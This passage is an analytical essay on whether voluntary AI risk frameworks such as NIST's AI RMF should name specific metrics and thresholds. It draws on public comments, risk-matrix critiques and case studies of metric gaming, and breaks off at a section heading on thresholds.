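# Quantitative metrics in voluntary AI risk frameworks: whether to specify them and how to validate them

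## What voluntary AI risk frameworks now say about measurement

A voluntary AI risk framework is guidance on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of artificial intelligence that organisations can ignore without penalty. A prominent American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote it for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

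Under NIST's framework, organisations should measure the risks of their AI systems, but NIST does not specify which metrics to use or what results are good enough. People disagree about whether it should. Some think the framework should name particular metrics that have a mathematical justification. Others think each organisation should choose its own, since it knows its product and customers. A third view is that organisations may choose their own metrics if they justify and report their choice in a standard way.

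Suppose two banks each put a customer-service chatbot on their website, and both follow NIST's framework. The first bank tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions with known answers and finds 2% of the replies wrong, which is below its own limit of 3%. The second bank counts the customers who give up on the chatbot and ask for a human, and finds 14 a day against a limit of 20. Both banks report acceptable risk. But a customer who is given the wrong overdraft fee, and believes it, will not ask for a human. If the second chatbot handles 5,000 questions a day and gets 10% of them wrong, it gives 500 wrong answers a day, and the count could still be 14. The first bank's error rate does not show which errors cost customers money. The framework does not require either bank to try the other's measure.

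### Risk, metrics and thresholds

NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Its definition includes good consequences, but here "risk" refers only to harm. A metric is a defined procedure that assigns a number to a property of an AI system or its use, such as the percentage of wrong answers. Neither bank's metric measures risk itself. An error rate gives some information about the probability of harm but not its size, and a count of requests for a human is at best an indirect sign of either.

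A threshold is the value of a metric at which somebody has to decide or act. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade distinguished thresholds from metrics in a comment on an early draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), using a chatbot as his example. The metric was the number of customers a day who escalate to a human representative, and the threshold was 20 a day, at which point the manager might launch a review.

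A voluntary framework can still be prescriptive. A framework is voluntary if organisations may decline to use it, and non-prescriptive if it sets outcomes but leaves open the method, the metric and the acceptable value. A recipe, for example, is voluntary but highly prescriptive, because nobody has to cook the dish but the recipe specifies the quantities. So the fact that NIST's framework is voluntary does not by itself settle whether it should contain specific metrics.

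Validation also has two senses that are easy to confuse. For AI systems, NIST adopts the International Organization for Standardization's definition of validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that the requirements for a specific intended use have been met. Validating a metric means gathering evidence that its values support the conclusions people draw from them. The second bank could validate its chatbot against a written requirement of "fewer than 20 requests for a human a day" without checking whether that number is closely related to harm. "Reliable" also has two senses. NIST calls a system reliable if it performs as required, without failure, over a given time, whereas a metric is reliable if it gives the same value when somebody measures an unchanged system again.

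### How NIST's framework treats measurement

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. In MAP, an organisation works out what a system is for, whom it might affect and what could go wrong, and makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead. In MEASURE, it analyses and monitors the risks it has found. In MANAGE, it assigns resources to those risks, treats them and plans for incidents.

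Each function breaks down into short outcome statements. MEASURE has 22, in four groups: choosing methods and metrics, evaluating the system, tracking risks over time, and gathering feedback on whether the measurement works. NIST calls these activities TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

It helps to follow a single risk through NIST's statements and see where the numbers come from.

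- Under MAP 1.5 the organisation determines its own risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives.
- Under MAP 5.1 it documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of AI in similar contexts and public incident reports.
- Under MEASURE 1.1 it selects metrics, starting with the most significant risks.
- Under MEASURE 2.3 it measures performance, "qualitatively or quantitatively", in conditions similar to those of actual use.
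- Under MEASURE 2.6 it demonstrates that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance.
- Under MANAGE 1.1 it decides whether development or deployment should proceed.

The organisation supplies every value in this chain, including the final limit, which is how both banks arrive at "acceptable". The comparison in MEASURE 2.6 is also difficult because the remaining risk and the tolerance must be on the same scale, and the statements include no method for converting an error rate, or a count of frustrated customers, into a probability and a size of harm.

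NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, report measures of uncertainty, and compare performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Accuracy figures should come from realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. People other than the system's front-line developers should take part in regular assessments, although the wording ("and/or independent assessors") lets a company do this entirely in-house. The wording is also loose where NIST says that testing processes should be "objective, repeatable, or scalable" once an organisation has completed MEASURE. Read literally, that "or" would allow a test that can be run on a million conversations even if nobody could get the same result twice.

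The framework also briefly covers validation of metrics. Under MEASURE 1.2, organisations regularly assess whether their metrics are appropriate, and under MEASURE 2.13 they evaluate and document how effective their metrics and testing processes are. MAP 2.3 includes "construct validation", which means checking that a metric captures the concept it is named after. NIST sets no standard for what the MEASURE 2.13 evaluation has to show. If the second bank did it conscientiously, it would notice that its count misses everyone who believed a wrong answer, but it could also just write a paragraph declaring the count effective.

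Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations also document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and under MEASURE 3.2 they consider ways to track risks for which no metrics are available yet. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low. Qualitative methods are acceptable throughout MEASURE, so an organisation could follow much of it with few numbers.

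The NIST framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on context and use. It says organisations should follow any criteria already set by laws, regulations or sector guidelines, and elsewhere "should define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves. It also leaves the choice of specific metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement. Separately, it warns that organisations can oversimplify measurements or game them. NIST comes closest to setting a fixed limit, though without a number, when it says that developers and deployers should safely stop work on a system that is already doing severe harm, or poses a catastrophic risk, until they can manage the risk. It attaches no probability to "catastrophic", so two developers could accept this limit and still disagree about whether it applies to them.

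### How the framework came to be this way

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework. NIST (2021) began with a public request for information on how organisations might address the full scope of AI risk and how to construct a framework for managing it. NIST planned to use the responses in drafting the framework, and extended the deadline for them from 19 August to 15 September 2021.

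In March 2022 NIST published the initial draft, which listed ten aims for the framework. The fourth was that it "should offer taxonomy, terminology, definitions, metrics, and characterizations for AI risk". The seventh was that it should be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", a catalogue of outcomes and approaches with no "one-size-fits-all requirements". Strictly speaking, these two aims are compatible, because NIST could have published a list of metrics, with formulas and advice on when each one applies, without requiring anyone to use them.

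The final version, published in January 2023, reproduces both attributes verbatim in an appendix, but the document clearly fits only the seventh. The table of MEASURE outcomes contains no formulas, named benchmarks or acceptable values. The closest NIST comes to offering metrics is a few passing examples, such as false positive and false negative rates for accuracy, or response times to system failures for safety. It refers readers to the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion, for measurement practices.

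The draft was, if anything, more explicit about limits. In it, NIST defined thresholds as values that set "concrete decision points and operational limits", but prescribed none and left them to system owners, industries, communities or regulators. NIST also warned that the framework was not a checklist and should not be used to certify an AI system. That warning is consistent with the absence of thresholds, since certification needs a pass mark. When a company announces that it follows the framework, customers therefore learn something about its procedures but very little about how its system scored.

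### Where things stand in December 2026

NIST is revising the framework for reasons that have little to do with measurement. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed this revision among its tasks under the plan, with support for "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models" as a separate item. In June 2026, NIST's main web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August, NIST's online *Executive Summary* still listed a revised version as "in progress" and gave no release date.

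The deletions the Action Plan ordered would not change the passages on choosing metrics and thresholds. They might affect a few peripheral outcomes, such as MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training AI models, or MAP 1.2, which includes demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Separately, NIST had already committed to a formal review of the framework, with input from the AI community, by 2028.

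NIST has also been extending the framework through profiles, which adapt it to one sector, technology or use. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and on 7 April 2026 it published a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure. Specific metrics seem to fit better in a profile than in the general framework, because a profile covers a narrower range of systems and harms. But NIST still describes the infrastructure profile cautiously, saying it will guide operators towards "specific risk management practices to consider".

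On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The two-page accord is a second voluntary scheme alongside NIST's, aimed at a handful of companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, among others. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls operate as intended. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator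 assesses whether they work. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to the White House statement reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

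Neither Mascellino's account of the four layers nor Stan's list of deadlines includes a metric or threshold. Yet an external auditor under the accord has to judge whether a company's controls are working, which is difficult without some measure of what working means. The internal standards due in January could give each company its own measure. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might eventually produce a shared measure. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its internal standards are due, although the auditor would presumably want to check the company against them. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

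## The case for writing specific metrics into the framework

If NIST named the metrics, the auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire would know what to check, and customers could compare two banks' chatbots. The strongest version of this proposal is for NIST to publish a short list of metrics for each common use of AI, with a formula and test procedure for each metric and, where there is enough evidence, a threshold. Organisations could still ignore the list, but any that claimed to follow the framework would have to report their results on those metrics.

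Some people also want the metrics to be mathematically justified. This can mean that a metric is defined precisely enough that anyone with the same data computes the same number, that it is derived from stated assumptions, or that it comes with a proved guarantee, such as an upper limit on how often a system will be wrong. Most of the arguments for naming metrics depend only on a precise definition.

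### What people asked NIST for

Explicit requests for mathematically justified metrics are hard to find among the comments NIST received. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, came close when it told NIST that "measuring risk quantitatively should be a key aspect" of the framework, so that goals could be clearly defined. *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI* (2021) treated measurement as necessary to put principles such as accountability into practice, but accepted qualitative measures as well as quantitative ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, later asked NIST to ensure that evaluation methods and metrics are rigorous and scientifically grounded (CDT, 2024). A metric could meet any of these requests without a mathematical proof or derivation.

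Rebellion Defense, an American defence software company, complained that NIST's AI RMF Playbook was too broad for any organisation to assess in full, since it covers everything from algorithmic bias to the carbon footprint of computing. The company expected organisations to cherry-pick the criteria they assessed, so that similar technologies would get different treatment and NIST would be "lending its brand out to whitewash other organization's brands". It asked for a smaller set of criteria that organisations can assess with user research and testing.

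Rebellion Defense told NIST that safety standards are "less about testing and more about communication", so its request was not for mathematical metrics. It gave the example of aviation, where standards specify which problems may trigger a cockpit alert and when the alert may interrupt the pilots. It also rejected the usual definition of risk, arguing that a design is risky to the extent that it stops operators from judging the danger and dealing with failures, regardless of how likely something is to go wrong. A short list based on these ideas might contain design rules and no metrics.

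The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, came closer to asking for named metrics in its response to NIST's 2021 request for information. It gave the example of a system that looks for cancer in MRI scans. A false alarm leads to unnecessary and costly procedures, and a missed tumour delays treatment, but a plain accuracy figure counts each as one error. The center wanted NIST to analyse the consequences of different types of error and to advise on which fairness metrics suit each application's context and risk level. Fairness metrics can conflict, so people who analyse the same data can reach very different conclusions.

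The same response stated that fairness "can never truly be defined mathematically" and repeated NIST's call for a non-prescriptive framework. These positions are compatible if NIST recommends imperfect metrics and explains where each one is least misleading. In a later comment, the Bipartisan Policy Center reported that many stakeholders still felt they lacked clear guidance.

### What named metrics would make possible

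The most obvious benefit of specific metrics is that they make systems easier to compare. A customer can't tell whether 2% wrong answers is better than 14 requests for a human a day, but could compare two error rates from the same test. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for international protocols in AI governance, proposes a "minimum viable" set of standard metrics for bias, energy consumption and data provenance (where the training data came from). Developers would report energy consumption for the same task on the same hardware, measured the same way. Otherwise, a model might look efficient only because its developer ran it on newer chips. Each country would still set its own legal limits, so two regulators could make different decisions based on the same figure.

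Named metrics also make it easier to catch a false claim. If a bank says its chatbot poses "low risk", hardly any event would prove it wrong. If it says the chatbot gets at most 3% of a published set of questions wrong, anyone with access can check by asking the chatbot those questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly argues that a forecast containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to falsify than a number, and so less useful for improving the next forecast. Rebellion Defense saw the same weakness in the Playbook, which has so many factors to consider that every analysis is incomplete, and an organisation can blame any failure on that incompleteness.

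The AI company xAI voluntarily named its benchmarks in its safety framework, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, called xAI's framework "laudably specific" about benchmarks. But it gave xAI only 25% for tracking and monitoring risks, because xAI had provided little detail on its overall system for managing them.

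Organisations that choose their own metrics can pick a test they pass. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and its developer can choose among ten. If the results are independent, the chance that the system passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If NIST had named the test in advance, the chance would have stayed at 20%. Real tests overlap, so the advantage of choosing is probably smaller. But developers can benefit from it without being dishonest, since a team that sincerely believes its system is safe will easily find reasons to prefer a metric that supports that belief.

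EU law has a related loophole. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system must have it assessed again, but if the rules are loose, the provider can argue that a modification was minor. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) suggests that governance bodies could partly close this loophole by adopting standard metrics for monitoring systems already in use, which would let auditors check how much a system had changed.

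If the framework named metrics, outsiders would also know more about what following it means. Rebellion Defense said that a voluntary framework could make customers more confident in a company's product and let the company show regulators that any harm was not the result of negligence. Both benefits depend on outsiders knowing what the company did. Englander and Wang (2021), commenting with two colleagues, warned that organisations often draw up lists of great principles that end up "being mostly a PR piece". The Bipartisan Policy Center suggested grading federal agencies on their use of the framework, as Congress already grades their IT in an annual scorecard. Grading would be much easier if agencies had measured results.

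A clear meaning matters more if adoption is no longer voluntary. Sheh, Geappen and Dieteman (2022), in *Response to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, thought government agencies, trade standards bodies and insurers would probably adopt parts of the framework and dictate its use to others. They asked NIST to adjust its language with this in mind, and did not ask for named metrics. But an insurer that requires its customers to follow the current framework will receive documents that it can't easily compare.

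Metrics also let an organisation commit to a decision before it sees the result. A bank that commits in January to withdrawing its chatbot if the error rate goes above 3% will find it harder to explain away a rate of 4% in June. In their comment to NIST, Englander and Wang cited two precedents from finance, the Basel Accords for banks and the EU's Solvency II directive for insurers, which tie the capital a firm must hold to measures of its risk. But banks and insurers have long records of losses to work from. Englander and Wang described quantifying risk as the greatest challenge, because some AI risks are too rare to measure, lack data or are still unknown.

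### IBM's proposal for quantitative assessments

In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, IBM researchers Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) describe in more detail how standard metrics might work. They consider an organisation that has bought or inherited an AI model and does not know how its developers built it. They propose assessing the model as it stands, as a home inspector assesses a house.

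Their example of a mature standard is the US law that limits how many kilowatt-hours a year refrigerators and freezers of various capacities may use. An inspector can check the limit with a meter, without knowing how the manufacturer designed the compressor. The limit also depends on test procedures, labels and a process for revising the rules, all of which took decades to develop. It applies directly to what the law aims to save, electricity, which has a single unit. AI risks are harder to measure this way, because unfair loan decisions and leaked personal data have no common unit, and the harm they cause depends heavily on where an organisation uses the system.

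Piorkowski and colleagues list five dimensions of risk that an assessor can measure with only the model and its data:

- performance and uncertainty, such as accuracy on a test set and how sure the model is of each prediction;
- fairness, meaning whether the model treats one group less favourably for no relevant reason;
- privacy, meaning whether an outsider can use the model to infer personal information about people in the training data;
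- adversarial robustness, meaning how well the model resists people who manipulate its inputs or try to copy it;
- explainability, meaning whether people can learn why the model made a particular decision.

Explainability seems the least ready of the five, since Piorkowski and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the field still needs ways to assess it.

It seems possible to measure an AI system's risks without fully understanding how the system works. Assessors can feed a model difficult inputs and check its outputs, although such tests only cover the inputs that somebody thought to try. NIST wrote in its second draft, as quoted in Insights Association's *NIST Proposes a Risk Management Approach for Artificial Intelligence*, that a useful mathematical representation of what drives an AI system's behaviour "is not fully known", and that this made current methods for measuring risk inadequate.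 Travers, in *Comments on the 2nd draft*, wanted NIST to replace "inadequate" with "difficult to apply as is". CRA-I and CCC, two groups that represent computing researchers, objected that a passage in the draft wrongly implied that measuring risk requires understanding a model's inner workings.

Piorkowski and colleagues also give five properties that a risk metric should have. The two banks' metrics do very differently on them.

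| Property | Requirement | Error rate on 1,000 questions | Daily requests for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | An unchanged system gets the same value, whoever measures it | Yes, if the bank keeps the same questions and averages several runs | No: a busy day raises the count |
| Valid | The metric measures the intended concept | Partly: it measures wrong answers but not the money they cost | Poorly: it misses customers who believe a wrong answer |
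| Significant | A difference in values indicates a meaningful difference in risk | Only for large gaps: 2% and 2.5% could differ by chance | Doubtful: 14 and 20 might reflect only the number of customers |
| Applicable | The metric works across different types of model | Yes, for any chatbot that answers questions | Yes, for any chatbot that can hand over to staff |
| Monotonic | An improvement in the system improves the score | Yes, if the questions resemble those of real customers | No: more convincing wrong answers lower the count |

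NIST could use these criteria to reject the count of requests without proving any theorem. Deciding what to put on the list would be harder. Piorkowski and colleagues report more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, and add that acceptable values usually depend on context. They also describe New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires independent auditors to assess bias and publish the results but sets no threshold, so an applicant can look up a tool's score without learning whether it is acceptable.

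Piorkowski and colleagues also see a conflict between standardising an assessment and fitting it to the use. Fairness to people is irrelevant for a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and a model behind a company firewall may be less exposed to attackers. If two assessments leave out different risks for such reasons, it is unclear how to compare their overall scores. Supporters of named metrics can partly answer this by choosing metrics separately for each use of AI, perhaps in NIST's profiles, since a list for bank chatbots seems much more feasible than one for all AI.

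### Why verbal ratings are a weak alternative

NIST's framework allows qualitative methods, so an organisation can follow it by describing risks as low, medium or high. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating to each combination of probability and consequence. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises the framework for lacking "specific quantification protocols" and calls the results of risk matrices arbitrary and inconsistent. Some methods designed specifically for AI also use matrices, including the one in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025).

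Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, accuses untrained risk managers of turning AI risk management into a "checklist placebo". Data scientists already use numbers to train and test their models, so replacing those numbers with coloured grids discards information. However, Enríquez wants organisations to customise their metrics to each risk scenario, which differs from using a standard list.

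Much of this criticism goes back to *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a mathematical analysis of the grids. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

It is easy to construct an example. Suppose a bank scores probability and consequence from 0 to 1, where a consequence of 1 means a loss of $1 million, and measures the size of a risk by multiplying the two. It cuts both scales at 1/3 and 2/3 and rates the cells like this:

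| | Consequence below 1/3 | Consequence 1/3 to 2/3 | Consequence above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability above 2/3** | low | medium | high |
| **Probability 1/3 to 2/3** | low | medium | medium |
| **Probability below 1/3** | low | low | low |

A data leak has a probability of 0.34 and a consequence of 0.34, which multiply to 0.116, an expected loss of about $116,000. The grid rates the leak medium. Wrong advice about fees has a probability of 0.33 and a consequence of 0.66, which multiply to 0.218, or about $218,000. The grid rates the wrong advice low. A manager who deals with the higher ratings first would spend money on the data leak, although the wrong advice is nearly twice as large a risk.

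The bank can't fix this by choosing better ratings for the cells. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof that this pattern of ratings is the only one that meets three reasonable conditions for a three-by-three grid with three ratings. Every risk rated high must be larger than every risk rated low. A risk that grows steadily in both probability and consequence must not jump straight from low to high. Risks of equal size should also get equal ratings, but Cox enforces this condition only for the low and high cells because no grid can satisfy it everywhere.

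If the bank raised the cell containing the wrong advice to a medium rating, it would also raise a risk with a probability of 0.01 and a consequence of 0.4, whose product is only 0.004. That risk would then outrank one in the bottom-left corner with a probability and consequence of 0.33 each, whose product is 0.109. This happens because risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so every cell that the curve crosses contains both larger and smaller risks.

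The errors get worse if frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is a common pattern. Cox found that matrices can then be "worse than useless", because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Organisations also do not always use the best available matrix. JPT's *Risk management* describes a review of papers that used risk matrices, and most of those papers coloured the cells inconsistently.

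People also disagree about which rating to give. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%. They disagreed mostly where the evidence was a written description rather than something they could inspect, such as a published checksum (a code for verifying that nobody has altered a file). This supports Rebellion Defense's request for testable criteria, whether or not they are numerical.

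Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices. He accepts that they have many limitations but argues that they keep a workshop on track and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. The levels can also be defined more carefully. Glen Alleman, commenting on the Eight to Late article, described a crewed spaceflight programme that used specific engineering terms for all five levels of each scale. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes basing the ratings on probabilistic forecasts, so that forecasters can later check how well their warnings did.

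Cox's critique is strong evidence against coloured grids but much weaker evidence for any particular AI metric. If the bank knows the probability and the loss, it can multiply them and doesn't need a grid. Most AI metrics don't supply both numbers, so a bank that doesn't know them would need a quantitative model of the risk to derive them from test results.

### What supporters still have to show

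This argument holds only if the metrics NIST names are valid. A poor metric in the framework would do more damage than one at a single bank, because many more organisations would rely on it. If NIST had picked the number of requests for a human, banks would now report a misleading figure, even though it would be comparable and easy to check.

Supporters also have to show that named metrics give more consistent results than free choice, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examines threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters answered 21 specific questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. The band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). This suggests that a fixed procedure can work well if it breaks a judgement into narrow questions.

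The results in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) were much worse. Three experts rated AI responses about mental health on the same set of factors, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, mainly because they had different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress, not different interpretations of a shared standard. NIST could impose one of those views by writing it into a metric, but it would then be settling a clinical dispute. Neither experiment included a group that chose its own metrics, so neither shows how much consistency NIST would gain by specifying metrics.

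## The case for leaving the choice of metrics to each organisation

The opposing view is that NIST should leave disputes like the one over mental-health responses to individual organisations, because each knows its own system and the people it affects. People who hold this view need not oppose measurement. A bank could publish ten metrics for its chatbot every month and still object to NIST choosing them.

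### Differences between uses

NIST aims for the framework to be "universally applicable to any AI technology", which makes a single list of metrics awkward. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, gave an example in its comments on NIST's second draft of August 2022. A system that analyses weather-sensor data and sends the results to another machine holds no personal data, so privacy tests that matter for a hiring tool would be wasted on it. ITI thought that applying the same requirements to both would be onerous and hinder innovation "with no corresponding benefit".

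Separate lists for each use would deal with this example, but two systems with the same use can still need different limits. One bank's chatbot might only give opening hours, while another's can move money between accounts. An error limit of 3% is probably stricter than necessary for the first and much too lax for the second. NIST could split the list again, but each split requires more knowledge of particular products, which their makers know better than NIST does.

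Even identical results can mean different things. Suppose two banks replace staff with chatbots that each get 2% of questions wrong. If the staff got 5% wrong at the first bank and 0.5% wrong at the second, service has improved at the first and worsened at the second. ITI asked NIST to discuss this kind of comparison, since manual processes have risks and biases of their own. In the final framework, NIST agrees that systems which replace human work need a human baseline, but adds that such baselines are difficult to systematise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

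These examples seem to be a better argument for additional metrics than for having none in common. Both banks could report an error rate on the same questions alongside their staff's error rate, then add whatever metrics their own product needs. Free choice also means that the company that develops a system may use different risk metrics from the company that deploys it, and may not disclose them, a problem NIST itself lists. A bank that buys its chatbot might then be unable to use any of the seller's test results. In Avanade's comments on the second draft, Chris McClean considered this problem only a minor source of difficulty in measuring risk.

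### NIST's doubts about the science

In its section on risk measurement, NIST describes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. It says that measuring at different stages of a system's life can give different results, and that risks in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. Opaque systems and poor documentation make measurement harder. In an appendix, NIST warns that representing complex human behaviour with mathematical models can remove context that people need to understand a system's effects. NIST presents these as challenges for organisations to consider, but does not explicitly give them as its reasons for naming no metrics.

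ITI had asked for a sentence much like the one about consensus, with the same phrase, "robust and verifiable measurement methods". It also wanted NIST to clarify that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is "high or infinite". NIST's final wording rules out inferring a low risk as well.

If there is no agreed way to measure something, an official metric could do harm by making one method look settled. Companies would build their testing around it, and researchers would have less reason to develop a better one. This is a good argument against NIST endorsing a metric permanently, but a weaker one against a provisional metric. NIST could publish a provisional metric with a list of its known faults, the uses it has been tested for, and an expiry date. NIST already calls the framework a "living document" and numbers its versions to allow for minor revisions.

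However, NIST revises its framework slowly. Nearly four years after version 1.0, the new version is still in progress, and NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework, according to a notice on its *Measure* page. A provisional metric from January 2023 could easily still be in force today, long after the chatbots it was meant for had disappeared. An expiry date would therefore have to take effect automatically.

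Immature measurement science is also a problem for organisations that choose their own metrics. If NIST's measurement specialists can't find a method they trust, a bank's compliance department may not find one either. But the bank has an easier task, because its metric only has to work for one chatbot.

It is also unclear how well free choice has worked. In the second draft, NIST encouraged organisations to evaluate whether the framework had improved their ability to manage AI risks. In *Response to the Second Draft*, a comment from the computing-research groups CRA-I and CCC, Danks and Meier-Hellstern (2022) wrote that this passage "seems to be crying out for some type of metric or quantification". In the final version, NIST said it intended to develop such metrics with others, and left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to its future work.

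### Harms that a metric leaves out

On 21 September 2022, Christine Custis of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, sent NIST a short document titled *Comments for 2nd draft of the NIST AI RMF*. Under the heading "Dangers of Metrics", Custis (2022) encouraged NIST to add a caution about oversimplifying human harms when assessing them with metrics, citing research on impact assessments, child welfare and journalism.

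*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines how governments and companies assess impacts on the environment, human rights, privacy and city finances, to see what assessments of algorithms could learn from them. It distinguishes an impact, which is something people have decided to measure, from the harm itself. With a hiring algorithm, for example, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm would be unfair exclusion from a job. Custis concluded from the report that institutions may bend impact metrics to their own bureaucratic needs, so that real harms are "missed, warped, or erased".

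One of their examples is a proposed development in Menlo Park, California, in 2016. Consultants hired by the city council converted its estimated effects on schooling, street safety and employment into a single metric, the effect on the city's budget. This made very different effects comparable, which is what supporters of named metrics want. But the budget effect includes the cost of schools to the city and gives very little information about how well they teach.

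A metric can also miss harms that occur even when a system works as intended. The Data & Society report gives the example of facial recognition. Errors can lead to wrongful arrests, and an accuracy metric would capture those errors. But the system could discourage people from assembling in public just as much if it were 100% accurate. If NIST named accuracy as the metric for facial recognition, developers would have a reason to reduce errors but not to address the effect on public assembly.

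Custis's second source gives the most detailed evidence of people attending to a metric instead of what it was meant to measure. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues studied a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest for eight months, attending 55 meetings and conducting 20 interviews. The state required caseworkers to score each foster child's mental-health needs with an assessment called CANS. The score also determined foster parents' payments, which were higher for children with greater needs. If foster parents thought the payment was too low, caseworkers raised the child's scores. One supervisor said there was "little to no attention paid to mental health needs".

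Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months and considered only the previous 30 days of behaviour, so foster parents who helped a child recover could lose income at the next assessment. Caseworkers were supposed to speak to teachers and others who knew the child, but with heavy caseloads they often spoke only to the foster parents, who had a motive to exaggerate the child's problems. Half of the people interviewed said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues and experience how to manipulate the scores.

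The agency also used 7ei, a tool it had developed itself. A team discusses and scores a case in seven areas, such as relationships and emotional regulation, and then plans how to help. The agency's leaders resisted combining the seven scores into one index because they thought people were more likely to manipulate assessments tied to a single metric. Of the 20 people interviewed, 17 appreciated the open discussion that 7ei allowed, although 11 said it added to an already heavy workload.

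This comparison favours local choice only to some extent. The state had attached a legal duty and money to CANS, while a list of metrics in a voluntary framework would initially come with neither. The agency's own tool also produced numbers, so its advantage may have come from using several of them or from team discussion. Saxena and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and observation at one agency and did not estimate how much caseworkers inflated the scores.

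Custis's third source was Christin's research on journalism, which, according to Custis, found that people respond to metrics in unexpected ways that depend on local circumstances. If that also holds for banks, two banks might respond differently to the same limit on chatbot errors. One might correct its chatbot's wrong answers, while the other might make its chatbot refuse any difficult question.

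NIST's final framework contains a warning, worded much like Custis's, that organisations might oversimplify or game their metrics. The section on risk measurement in the second draft had no such warning.

| Concern | Custis, September 2022 | NIST, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional interests | Institutions may bend measures to their "organizational and bureaucratic needs" | Developing metrics is "often an institutional endeavor" and may reflect unrelated factors |
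| Lost detail | Single metrics "can erase critical nuance" | Measurement approaches can "lack critical nuance" |
| Manipulation | Metrics can "open cases to gamification" | Organisations can game measurement approaches |
| Unforeseen responses | People respond in "unexpected, locally contingent ways" | People can come to rely on measurements "in unexpected ways" |

NIST's caution also covers differences between affected groups and contexts, which the second draft had already mentioned. The overlap with Custis's comment makes it plausible that NIST drew on it, but other people could have raised the same concerns.

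Custis asked for a warning about metrics, and her comment did not address who should choose them. An organisation that picks its own metric can miss a harm just as easily as NIST can, and it has more incentive to miss it. The Data & Society report warns against relying on "self-assessment and narrow technical metrics", so it supports neither the banks' current practice nor a short official list. It also argues that voluntary commitments to auditing are not accountability if the people who run a system also judge it. Like *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, it recommends keeping measured impacts as close as possible to actual harms and involving the communities affected. For a bank, this might mean counting the money that customers lose through wrong answers.

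### Why a threshold is a value judgement

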